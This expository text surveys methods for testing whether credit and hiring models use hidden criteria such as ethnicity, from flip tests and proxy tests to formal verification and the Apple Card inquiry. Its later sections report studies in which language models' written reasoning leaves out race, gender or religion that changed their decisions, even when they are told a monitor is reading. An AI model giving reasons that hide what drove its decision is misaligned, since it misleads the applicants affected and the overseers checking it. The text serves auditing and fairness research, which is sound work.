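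Other kinds of explanation help less. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of conditions leading to the decision. The auditor looks for the feature on that path and, if it isn't there, changes another entry to explore a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. For linear classifiers, anchors may in the worst case give the auditor no information beyond the decisions, because the auditor may already be able to predict the decision for every point an anchor covers. In experiments on standard datasets, Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors reduced the number of queries significantly and that auditing a tree took considerably fewer queries than the tree had nodes.

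These savings depend on the auditor knowing the type of model, much as a guarantee about complexity can make an explanation informative. They also assume that the provider answers truthfully. One false counterfactual would defeat the single-query audit, whereas the random-pair test needs only truthful decisions. Of these methods, only the random-pair test applies to the bank's neural network.

### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

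A provider can mislead an auditor without making a false statement. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if the provider's own criterion ranks another available one higher. In their example, Alice is refused a loan and truthfully told that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male, and the lender should have reported this instead because it had stated a preference for explanations with fewer changes.

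To test whether an auditor could notice the omission, the researchers explained the decisions of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on census data. Their program searches for a counterfactual by replacing entries in a person's file with values from other people, and it stops at the first combination that changes the decision. They used 100 random seeds for training the model or searching for counterfactuals. For each seed, one run could change any feature and another could not change sensitive features such as sex. Each run explained the same 500 cases.

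In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search, even though a search with fewer options might be expected to need more changes. Changing the random numbers or switching to another version of the search program could alter the results more than excluding the sensitive features did. An auditor who examined only the quality of the explanations could not tell selective reporting from ordinary variation.

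Being able to rerun the full procedure helps an auditor, but the auditor can still miss the omission by checking too few explanations. In another example, the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes while secretly avoiding sensitive features. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the claim, but for eight of the first hundred, a counterfactual with fewer changes was available. If the true rate is 8%, a random sample of ten would include no such case 43% of the time.

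Reproducing an explanation exactly shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that the provider tried no other procedure first and discarded the result. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance, for example with industry standards for the ranking criterion and a fixed set of random seeds. If the provider also states a limit on the type of model, an auditor can check the explanations against it. For example, if a lender says its model is linear, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, then the lender's claim, the explanations, or both must be false.

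Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately arrange explanations to conceal a criterion, so an auditor can't assume good faith.

However, proving that the lender selected an explanation is harder than proving that gender mattered. The auditor has to reconstruct which explanations were available and how the lender ranked them, whereas a flip test on Alice's file is enough to prove that gender mattered to her refusal. An auditor who has to choose between access to the code that produces the explanations and the right to query the network should therefore usually choose the right to query.

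### What each kind of access permits

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people with only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that a third party needs more access. They leave open which kinds would be enough. For the bank's claim about ethnicity, the main options compare as follows:

| The auditor has | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
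|---|---|---|
| One applicant's letter | Noticing a criterion that the letter names | Telling an omitted criterion from an unused one |
| Many applicants' files, decisions and letters | Finding contradictions when regions are large and stated | Checking explanations whose regions contain almost nobody |
| The code and seeds for the explanations | Checking that the letter follows the stated procedure | Finding out what the provider tried and discarded |
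| Unlimited queries to the network | Testing any chosen file or pair of files | Proving that no untested file would behave differently |
| The network's weights | Running tests privately and, for some networks, proving a claim about a whole range of inputs | Deciding which inputs are proxies |
| The training data, with ethnicity recorded | Measuring which inputs carry information about ethnicity | Showing whether the network uses that information |

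The ability to query a model matters most to the individual applicant. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes understanding a decision from being able to contest it, using the example of a woman refused credit because she had a short credit history and too much debt. To contest the refusal, she would need to check that the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether changes would alter the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. None of these steps requires the model's weights. She could do the first with her own file and the second with a few queries. The third requires other people's records, which a bank cannot simply hand over, so an intermediary would have to make the comparison.

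Access to the weights matters more when the auditor distrusts the bank. An auditor with a copy of the network can test it without the bank seeing the queries, so the bank cannot give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. The auditor must still confirm that the copy is the network that refused the applicant, for instance by rerunning a sample of past decisions. The weights may also let the auditor prove that changing ethnicity cannot reverse any decision within a stated region of inputs, though the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network and of the region.

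If ethnicity is not an input, an auditor cannot find its proxies by querying the model or inspecting its weights. The auditor needs records that link the inputs to ethnicity, and the training data can provide them only if the bank recorded ethnicity or someone can add it afterwards.

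## Testing for the criterion directly

The bank already has the access that an outside auditor would have to negotiate for. It holds the network, the applicant's file and thousands of other files, so it can test whether ethnicity affects decisions without relying on an explanation. Which test it needs depends on which exclusion claim it wants to make:

| Claim | Test | Access needed | Typical cost |
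|---|---|---|---|
| Changing ethnicity alone would not have changed this decision | Flip test on the applicant's file | Queries to the network that made the decision | One query per alternative ethnicity |
| Changing ethnicity alone rarely changes a decision | Flip tests on a random sample | The same, plus a random sample of real files | About 300 files for an upper limit of 1% |
| Changing ethnicity alone never changes a decision within a stated range of inputs | Formal verification | The network's weights | Seconds to hours for a small network, with no guarantee of an answer |
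| No stand-in for ethnicity made a difference | Proxy tests | Records that include ethnicity, plus queries | Obtaining the data and deciding which factors are legitimate |

### Changing ethnicity on the applicant's file

Suppose ethnicity is one of the network's inputs and the network is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same file. The bank retrieves the file as it stood on the day of the refusal and the version of the network that scored it, then reruns the file unchanged. If the score differs from the recorded one, the bank has the wrong file, the wrong network or the wrong processing steps, and must fix that first. It then changes the ethnicity entry to each of the other categories and compares each new score with the cut-off. With five categories, this takes four queries. If all four versions are refused, the bank can conclude without statistics that changing ethnicity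 alone would not have changed the outcome.

The test can still go wrong. Software often stores ethnicity as several yes/no columns, one for each category, and changing only one creates a record with two ethnicities or none. The bank may also apply rules outside the network, such as a different cut-off for some branches, so it should test the whole path from file to decision. If the file includes a letter or photograph that implies the applicant's ethnicity, changing the ethnicity entry leaves that information in place.

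Some changes also produce people who could not exist. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, tested networks trained on census data by changing protected attributes in every combination. They had to add rules to exclude cases such as a married woman whose relationship entry was "husband". The network's output for an impossible file is weak evidence of how the bank treats real people, although it does show how the network behaves.

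The bank should record scores as well as decisions. If the network adds two percentage points of risk for everyone in the minority, flipping the ethnicity entry changes the score on every file but reverses the decision only for people within two points of the cut-off. When the score changes but the decision doesn't, the test supports the claim that ethnicity did not alter this outcome, but refutes the claim that the network ignored ethnicity.

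### When either of two criteria would be enough

The flip test has an important exception, which the earlier example of an applicant who falls under two rules illustrates. The network refuses anyone whose utilisation exceeds 90%, and it also refuses anyone from the minority:

| | Utilisation 95% | Utilisation 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | Refused (the applicant) | Refused |
| Majority | Refused | Approved |

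The refusal is overdetermined because each of two criteria is enough to cause it, so only changing both leads to approval. The score may not reveal this either if each criterion alone pushes the risk close to 100%.

The bank should look for overdetermination by repeating the flip test after removing the reasons it gave. In this example, it lowers the utilisation to 60% and then compares the two ethnicities, which exposes the rule. This also exposes the network described earlier, which refuses minority applicants for a short history and majority applicants for high utilisation. A letter with two reasons has four combinations of reasons kept and removed, so testing five ethnicities takes 20 queries. The check covers only the reasons the bank removes, so a third sufficient reason that nobody listed could still hide the effect of ethnicity.

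Logic explains why a single flip misses these cases. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, work with abductive explanations. These are the minimal sets of entries behind the earlier definition of relevance, each of which guarantees the decision by itself. The applicant has two: utilisation above 90%, and membership of the minority. Sonna and Grastien build on two theorems by Darwiche and Hirth for yes/no inputs:

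- Flipping the protected attribute changes a person's decision if and only if every minimal explanation of that decision contains the attribute.
- The flip changes the decision for at least one possible person if and only if somebody has a minimal explanation that contains the attribute.

The applicant's utilisation is a complete explanation without ethnicity, so flipping ethnicity does not change this applicant's decision. The other explanation contains ethnicity, which proves that flipping it would change the decision on some other file.

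These explanations can omit a criterion too. The program that finds one starts with the whole file and tries to drop entries one at a time, keeping an entry only if dropping it would allow a different decision. It returns utilisation alone if it tries to drop ethnicity before utilisation, and ethnicity alone if the order is reversed. Both are correct minimal explanations of the same refusal, so a bank that chose the order could choose which one the applicant saw.

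### Flip tests on a sample

A claim about the bank's decisions in general needs more than one file. The bank can draw a random sample of real applications, flip ethnicity on each and count how many decisions change. Suppose that none do. To see how large the true rate could still be, let $p$ be the share of all applications on which the flip would change the decision. The chance that $n$ independent cases show no change is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

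$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the upper limit for 300 cases with no changes is 3/300, or about 1%. The earlier limits for samples with no disagreements come from the same calculation. If the sample contains changes, the claim that ethnicity never matters is false, but the bank can still put an upper limit on how often it matters. With three changes in 300, that limit is about 2.6%.

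For a small subgroup, the relevant $n$ is the number of sampled cases inside it. Suppose the network uses ethnicity only for people who rent and have a credit history shorter than two years, and that they make up 2% of applicants. A sample of 300 would contain about six of them. If all six decisions stay unchanged, that is still compatible with a true rate of change of up to 39% in the subgroup. The rule of three gives 50%, but it is a crude approximation for so few cases. Lowering the limit to 1% for this subgroup would take about 15,000 randomly drawn applications.

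An advantage of flip tests over comparing real groups is that every file can serve as a test case. The bank can change the ethnicity on majority applicants' files too, so it isn't limited to the few minority applicants it has. But the two groups may differ in income or credit history, and an effect confined to files typical of the minority would rarely show up in a sample of mostly majority files. The bank should therefore report results for each group separately.

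The calculation holds only for independent cases and a single test. Three hundred altered copies of one file don't count as 300 independent cases. If the true rate is 1%, a single sample of 300 has a 5% chance of showing no changes. But a bank that drew five such samples would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one with no changes, which it could then publish. The bank can prevent this by fixing the sample before the test and keeping a record of every test.

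The result also depends on which attributes the tester changes. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking networks inside a code editor, reports a test on 500 people from census data in which the prediction changed for 96% of them. The protected attributes were age (71 values), race (five), sex (two) and country of origin (42), which allow 29,820 combinations. The 96% rate therefore does not show how often changing race alone would change a prediction. A bank that makes a claim about ethnicity should change ethnicity alone, then test combinations such as ethnicity and sex separately.

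### Proxy tests when ethnicity is not an input

Deleting ethnicity from the inputs makes the direct claims true but proves little else. An extension of the earlier postcode example shows why. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, loan officers refused all 200 minority applicants and no one else, and that 180 of those 200 lived in one district, along with 20 majority applicants. The bank then trains a network to reproduce the officers' decisions, without ethnicity among its inputs. The officers refused 90% of applicants in the district and only 2.5% elsewhere, so the network learns to refuse everyone from the district and approve everyone else. It therefore refuses 90% of minority applicants and 2.5% of majority applicants.

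The bank can start by testing whether the network's permitted inputs could serve as a proxy for ethnicity. It takes records for which it knows ethnicity, trains a separate model to predict ethnicity from those inputs, and tests that model on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because if 4% of applicants belong to the minority, a model that always predicts "majority" is right 96% of the time. A better measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen minority applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen majority applicant. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and a value near 100% means that the inputs almost reveal ethnicity. A high value shows only that the network could have reconstructed ethnicity. A low value is reassuring if the predicting model was at least as flexible as the network, but a strong proxy could still exist for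 a few people.

Next, the bank compares decisions between the groups while holding legitimate factors fixed. It divides applicants into sets $s$ with similar values of those factors and averages the differences in refusal rates:

$$\Delta=\sum_s w_s\bigl[P(\text{refused}\mid\text{minority},s)-P(\text{refused}\mid\text{majority},s)\bigr],$$

where $w_s$ is the share of minority applicants who fall in set $s$. When there are too many factors to form sets, a regression does a similar job by estimating how much group membership changes the chance of refusal after accounting for the factors.

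The result can depend on which factors are held fixed. In the district example, the gap is 87.5 points if nothing is held fixed. If postcode counts as a legitimate factor and is held fixed, the gap is zero, because the network refuses everyone inside the district and nobody outside it. More generally, a deterministic network without ethnicity as an input gives identical files identical scores, so a comparison that holds all of its inputs fixed will never find a gap, however strong the proxies are. Holding too few factors fixed causes the opposite error. If the network refuses people only for high utilisation, and 40% of the minority have high utilisation but only 25% of the majority do, the raw gap is 15 points without any proxy for ethnicity. The bank should decide which factors are legitimate before it sees the results, and explain why.

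Even an uncontroversial factor such as income may reflect earlier discrimination, for instance in hiring. Holding income fixed excludes that part of the disadvantage from the measured gap. Causal methods try to separate the routes by which ethnicity could affect a decision. Popoola and Sheppard define one such standard, counterfactual fairness, as requiring a prediction to stay the same when the protected attribute and whatever it influences change in a causally consistent way. Applying this standard requires a causal diagram that somebody has to defend. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which applies a less demanding causal method to credit decisions, cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024. The reviewers found none that applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data, because the causal diagram is so hard to specify.

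Finally, the bank can test a suspected proxy by giving every applicant the same postcode, or shuffling postcodes among applicants as in the repair for SHAP values, and scoring all the files again with the same network. In the example, giving everyone a postcode outside the district removes the whole gap, so the gap depended on postcode. Retraining without postcode produces a new network, so it doesn't test the original one. The new network may use another proxy, such as the combination of employer type, years at the address and number of dependants, and keep much of the gap.

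The bank can test whether postcode mattered because of ethnicity by checking whether postcode predicts default within each ethnic group. If postcode predicts default across all borrowers but not within any group, its predictive value came from ethnicity. If it still predicts default within the groups, it carries some information beyond ethnicity, though the network may use both that information and postcode's link to ethnicity. The bank can run this check only on people it accepted, because repayment records don't exist for anyone else.

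The main difficulty with proxy tests is getting data on ethnicity. A bank that has not recorded it can ask applicants to volunteer it or estimate it from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates usually shrink the measured gap in refusal rates. Suppose the network refuses 40% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants, and the labelling errors are unrelated to its decisions. If 70% of the applicants labelled as minority and 2% of those labelled as majority actually belong to the minority, the measured refusal rates are 34% and 20.4%, a gap of 13.6 points instead of 20.

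### The Apple Card inquiry

The New York State Department of Financial Services used a group comparison of this kind when it investigated the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank could identify the factors behind each decision that people complained to the department about, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. None of these factors was an unlawful basis for a decision.

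Those explanations alone could not have settled whether the bank discriminated against women, for the same reasons that apply to the applicant's letter. The Department also searched the bank's records for discriminatory policies and ran a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the launch to the first complaints. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, and in some couples only one partner's name was on the mortgage.

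The size of the sample makes a large average difference unlikely. If half of the applicants were women and the bank approved about half of all applicants, a simple comparison of approval rates would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But an average can miss a large effect on a few people. If the chance of approval were 30 percentage points lower for 1% of the women, the average gap would also be 0.3 points.

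Readers cannot check the analysis because the Department published no coefficients or margins of error and did not list the credit characteristics it held fixed. It also did not explain how it determined applicants' sex, which lenders may not consider. The Department acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, so a lender that uses only financial factors can still pass on the effects. The inquiry therefore supports the claim that people with similar credit records were treated equally, but not the stronger claim that sex had no influence on those records. It also did not test whether flipping the applicant's sex would have changed any particular woman's decision.

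### Searching for a pair with a solver

No sample of files can show that ethnicity never changes a decision. Formal verification tries to prove it from the network's weights. The verifier receives a range for every input, such as ages from 18 to 90, and searches for two files that differ only in the protected attribute and get different results. If the attribute is not an input, no such pair exists, so proving that would not show whether the network uses proxies for the attribute.

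Akash and colleagues do this with a tool called HYFAIR. It gives a solver two copies of the same network, forces all the unprotected inputs to be equal in both copies and lets the protected ones differ. The solver then looks for the largest difference between the two outputs:

$$\max_{x,\,a,\,b}\;\bigl|f(x,a)-f(x,b)\bigr|,$$

where $x$ stands for the unprotected inputs and $a$ and $b$ for two values of the protected attribute. If the maximum is at most 0.05, the network counts as fair. This is possible because each neuron in these networks passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on and which are off, everything else is linear arithmetic. A network with 100 neurons needs 200 on/off variables for the two copies, and the solver tries to rule out most of their combinations without examining them one by one. *Concolic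 Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) also uses a doubled network, in its case to generate test pairs.

The solver may find a pair, prove that none exists, or run out of time. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, although verifiers have recently become much better at handling larger networks.

Many verifiers save time by computing bounds instead of exact outputs. These bounds can be wider than the true range of outputs, as they are for a small network in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026). A protected input $x_1$ runs from 0 to 8 and another input $x_2$ from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute $x_1+6x_2$ and $x_1-6x_2$, and the output is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of whatever they pass on. Each neuron can reach 14, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound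 of $1-2.8=-1.8$ on the output. But no single file brings both neurons to 14, and the lowest output any file can get is −0.6. If the cut-off were −1, every file would be above it, but the bounds would not prove this.

The verifier can solve this problem by dividing the range of $x_2$ into four equal parts and bounding each part separately. The lower bound is then −0.9 in every part, which completes the proof. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) automates this method. It repeatedly splits the range of inputs and reports the percentage it can certify, so it can give a partial answer when a complete proof fails.

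They tested 32 networks on an ordinary computer with a limit of 30 minutes each. The largest had 10,000 neurons but only six inputs, and the program resolved its whole input range in 101 seconds. It certified 97.6% of the range as fair and found the other 2.4% unfair. The networks closest to the bank's were five trained on German credit data, with 20 inputs and between 9 and 124 neurons. For these, the program certified between 33% and 99.8% of the range as fair with respect to age. The two networks with more than 99% certified were also the two least accurate. A network can be fair in this sense by hardly using its inputs or, in the extreme case, by giving everybody the same answer.

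Kim and colleagues found at least one unfair pair in all 32 networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier verifier, Fairify, had found pairs in 19 of 25 ordinary networks, left six undecided and certified none. Those 25 were among the 32, so the six undecided networks were unfair as well. A bank should not present an undecided result as a sign that its network passed.

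The percentages also need careful reading because they give equal weight to every combination of values. One of the German credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, very few of which resemble an applicant. A bank could certify 99% of these inputs and still have most of its real customers in the remaining 1%. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this problem by reporting the share of individual cases it can certify. For each case, the tool can also cover slight variations in the other entries, which a flip test on the file alone cannot do. For networks too large for exact analysis, it can use sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

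A certificate covers one version of a network, one protected attribute, the stated input ranges and the chosen tolerance. HYFAIR's tolerance of 0.05 allows ethnicity to change the score by up to 0.05. An applicant could then be refused at 0.52 while the same applicant with another ethnicity would be approved at 0.48, and the certificate would still hold. The search can also be incomplete. Akash and colleagues tested 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, allowing the solver 100 seconds. They describe two networks as certified, but their comparison shows that Fairify found discriminatory pairs in both. They acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point. Before relying on a certificate, the bank should check that the solver finished its proof rather than stopping without finding a pair.

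If a test finds a pair, the bank can try to repair the network. Ma and colleagues adjust its weights so that flips provably don't change the decision for a chosen set of cases. This removed an average of about 96% of the unfairness across their full datasets, compared with 71% for the best earlier method, but the proof covers only the chosen cases. Zhang and Sun instead start with a network that has learned so little that a verifier can certify it, then train it in a way that preserves the guarantee. Both methods give the bank a different network, which may treat future applicants better but is not evidence about the network that refused this applicant. The repaired network also needs new tests. When Akash and colleagues retrained networks on unfair cases, such cases usually became rarer, but the worst ones often became more extreme.

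### Proxies that follow from background knowledge

An auditor can also use logic to detect some proxies by adding facts about which combinations of entries occur among real people. Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The minimal explanation for his rating mentions his age, savings, marital status, and the length and purpose of his last credit (buying a car), but not his sex. However, the dataset contains no single women who want credit for a car, so everyone in it who fits the explanation is a man. Sonna and Grastien call such an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination.

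They also prove that whenever background knowledge allows a proxy, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one passes every flip test. The models differ only on files that no real person has. An applicant's clean flip test, like a SHAP value of zero, can therefore depend on how the network treats impossible files.

The method takes a lot of computation. Each attempt to drop an entry requires a proof that no file with the same remaining entries would get a different decision, so explaining one file with 20 inputs takes 20 proofs. The definition of a proxy is also strict, because the inference to the protected attribute must hold without exception. A district where 90% of residents belong to the minority would not count. Finally, a rule learned from a small dataset may be an accident. The German data contain 1,000 records, none of them for a single woman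 buying a car, but a bank could still receive such an application.

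## Networks that read text or images

A flip test needs an entry to change, but free text and photographs have no entry for ethnicity. Suppose the bank adds a second stage in which a language model reads the application, including the applicant's name, covering letter and employment history, and answers "approve" or "reject". The form doesn't ask about ethnicity, but the model could infer it from the applicant's name, school or way of writing, alone or in combination.

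### What a highlighted word leaves open

An attribution method gives a number to each word of a text or each patch of an image, and software usually displays the numbers as highlights. Suppose the highlighted words in the applicant's letter are "Morehouse College", a college in Atlanta with mostly Black students. The model may have used the college's reputation, its location or the applicant's race, and the highlight would look the same in each case. Similarly, a highlight over the face in a photograph could equally mean that the model inferred ethnicity, inferred age or checked that the picture was sharp.

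When several clues point to the same thing, an explanation can also attribute only a small effect to each. Suppose an applicant's name, school and club membership each reveal their ethnicity, and the model adds 30 points of risk once it has inferred that ethnicity. Deleting any one clue doesn't change the risk score, because the other two remain. SHAP splits the 30 points, giving each clue 10. A letter limited to two reasons could then list a missed payment (15 points) and a short credit history (12 points) and omit all three clues.

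For text, as for tables, a good faithfulness score does not rule out hidden criteria. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which rights were at issue in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then retrained it with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes in its internal representations. The penalty did not reduce the disparities between demographic groups, but it made the SHAP explanations less sufficient in all five training runs. Because explanation quality changed while fairness did not, they conclude that fairness has to be measured directly.

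### Language models that screen job applicants

The direct test for a hidden criterion in text is to change the clues to it and compare the decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied the names and pronouns in 111 résumés of information technology workers, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, decided whom to interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

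With short prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. A bank that tests its model on short prompts could therefore miss a bias that appears with real applications.

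The largest gaps reached 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from the company's text did not change this. A claim that race and gender played no part in the decisions is false whichever group benefits.

Removing names would not have solved the problem either. In another experiment, the researchers used anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, so this result alone does not show that the models inferred race.

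The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' justifications. The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged either. By the rule of three, the true rate of acknowledgment in that setting is unlikely to exceed about 5%.

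In one pair, the model accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". The candidate's government background and the résumé's poor format appeared in both traces as concerns. In the Williams trace, her experience outweighed these concerns, while in the Baker trace they were grounds for rejection. Baker could have received a specific and accurate list of weaknesses without learning that another candidate with the same weaknesses had been accepted.

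### Removing race and gender from the internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also changed what happened inside the open models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The researchers collected activations for texts about people of different races, averaged them for each group and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gives a direction $u$ along which the two groups differ. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

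$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u.$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The researchers did the same for gender. This reduced all the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and most to less than one point.

The edit also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from separate synthetic texts that did not involve these colleges. This is their best evidence that the college names affected the decision at least partly through race, which a highlight on "Morehouse College" cannot show.

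However, the edit may change more than the use of race and gender. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it raised the average acceptance rate of one model, Gemma 3 12B, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But if the edit only raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, closing a race gap and a gender gap of 12 points each would raise the average by about 12 points, which is less than the observed 13.5. A decision that changes under the edit is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that race or gender mattered.

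### Reasons that the model writes itself

A program uses a known rule to fit a surrogate from outside the network, so anyone with the same access can measure the fit and find out why a factor is missing. When a language model writes its own reasons, no such procedure links them to the computation behind its decision. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, but so can parts of the application that the reasons don't mention.

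A language model can justify a decision it did not make. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models descriptions of people together with decisions about credit, hiring, medical priority or legal risk, and asked only for an explanation. The models also wrote justifications for the opposite decision in the same case. A bank that asks a model to explain a refusal could get a convincing letter, whatever caused the refusal.

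Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. Their program uses a language model to suggest factors that might matter, then creates two versions of each application that differ in one factor. One reversed decision is weak evidence because answers can vary from run to run, so the program tests whether reversals in one direction significantly outnumber those in the other. It reports a factor as unverbalised if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the reversals.

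They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found these unverbalised influences:

| Applicants the models favoured | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| People with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| People who wrote more formally | 2 | 3.3 and 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 points |

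The religious influence appeared in Claude Sonnet 4. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of all the decisions that religious affiliation reversed. The preferences for better English and formal writing could also disadvantage an ethnic group, even if the model never infers anyone's ethnicity.

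An explicit denial is little better evidence than silence. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, often mentioned demographic details and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts such a denial as a mention and can set the factor aside for that reason, without establishing whether the denial is true. A clean result from the program does not rule out a hidden influence either. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases that Arcuschin and colleagues planted in a model's instructions, and it can test only factors that a person or another language model has proposed.

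### How often reasoning models disclose an influence

Researchers have measured disclosure by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Veldanda cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models and six types of hint. It calculates a faithfulness rate, the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

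A model's reasoning can mention information without recording the decision to act on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (August 2026). They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for an opinion. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the user's preference came with reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

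The information came either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history. All 15 models disclosed most often when the user's message stated the preference and least often when they had to infer it from a returned document. Depending on the model, the disclosure rate was 8 to 77 percentage points higher for users' messages than for returned documents. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

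The bank's model would often be in the least favourable of these conditions, because it would retrieve the applicant's file and infer ethnicity from a name or a school. The comparison is imperfect because the study concerned users' preferences, and models may treat protected attributes differently. The researchers also found that a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detected the influence only moderately well from the transcripts. For returned documents, it did not do detectably better when it had the reasoning than when it had only the answer.

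Frontier models may be getting harder to understand from their written reasoning, according to recent evidence cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026). The report proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators so that outsiders can follow the trend.

### Assurances that an attribute played no part

Language models also write explanations for other systems' decisions, including those of networks like the bank's original one. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens trained random forests on four datasets about credit, employment and education without giving them the protected attributes. Five language models then turned the three largest SHAP values for each unfavourable decision into a letter. In the main condition, the prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes and stated that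 the forest had not used them.

Excluding one dataset on school students, the letters mentioned a protected attribute 46 times, and 45 of these mentions were assurances that it had not been used. On the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote such assurances for 19 of 50 non-white applicants and 6 of 50 white ones. One read "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The applicant's race affected who received an assurance, since the share fell from 38% to 10% when the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else.

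These assurances are accurate about direct use, because the forests had no such inputs. But the language model had not examined the forest and was repeating information from the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the SHAP values showed whether other inputs acted as proxies, and an applicant could easily read "played no role" as ruling out proxies too. The assurances also took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters with an assurance mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's secondary features (those outside the top three), compared with 23.6% for letters without one.

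Some letters contained the opposite mistake and cited a criterion that the forest had not used. In letters to some students in poor health, GPT-4o mini wrongly listed their health as a factor in the prediction. The smaller models also often reversed the meaning of an attribution. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. The two most expensive models made far fewer such errors. Even a letter that reports the SHAP values accurately can rule out a hidden criterion only if those values can.

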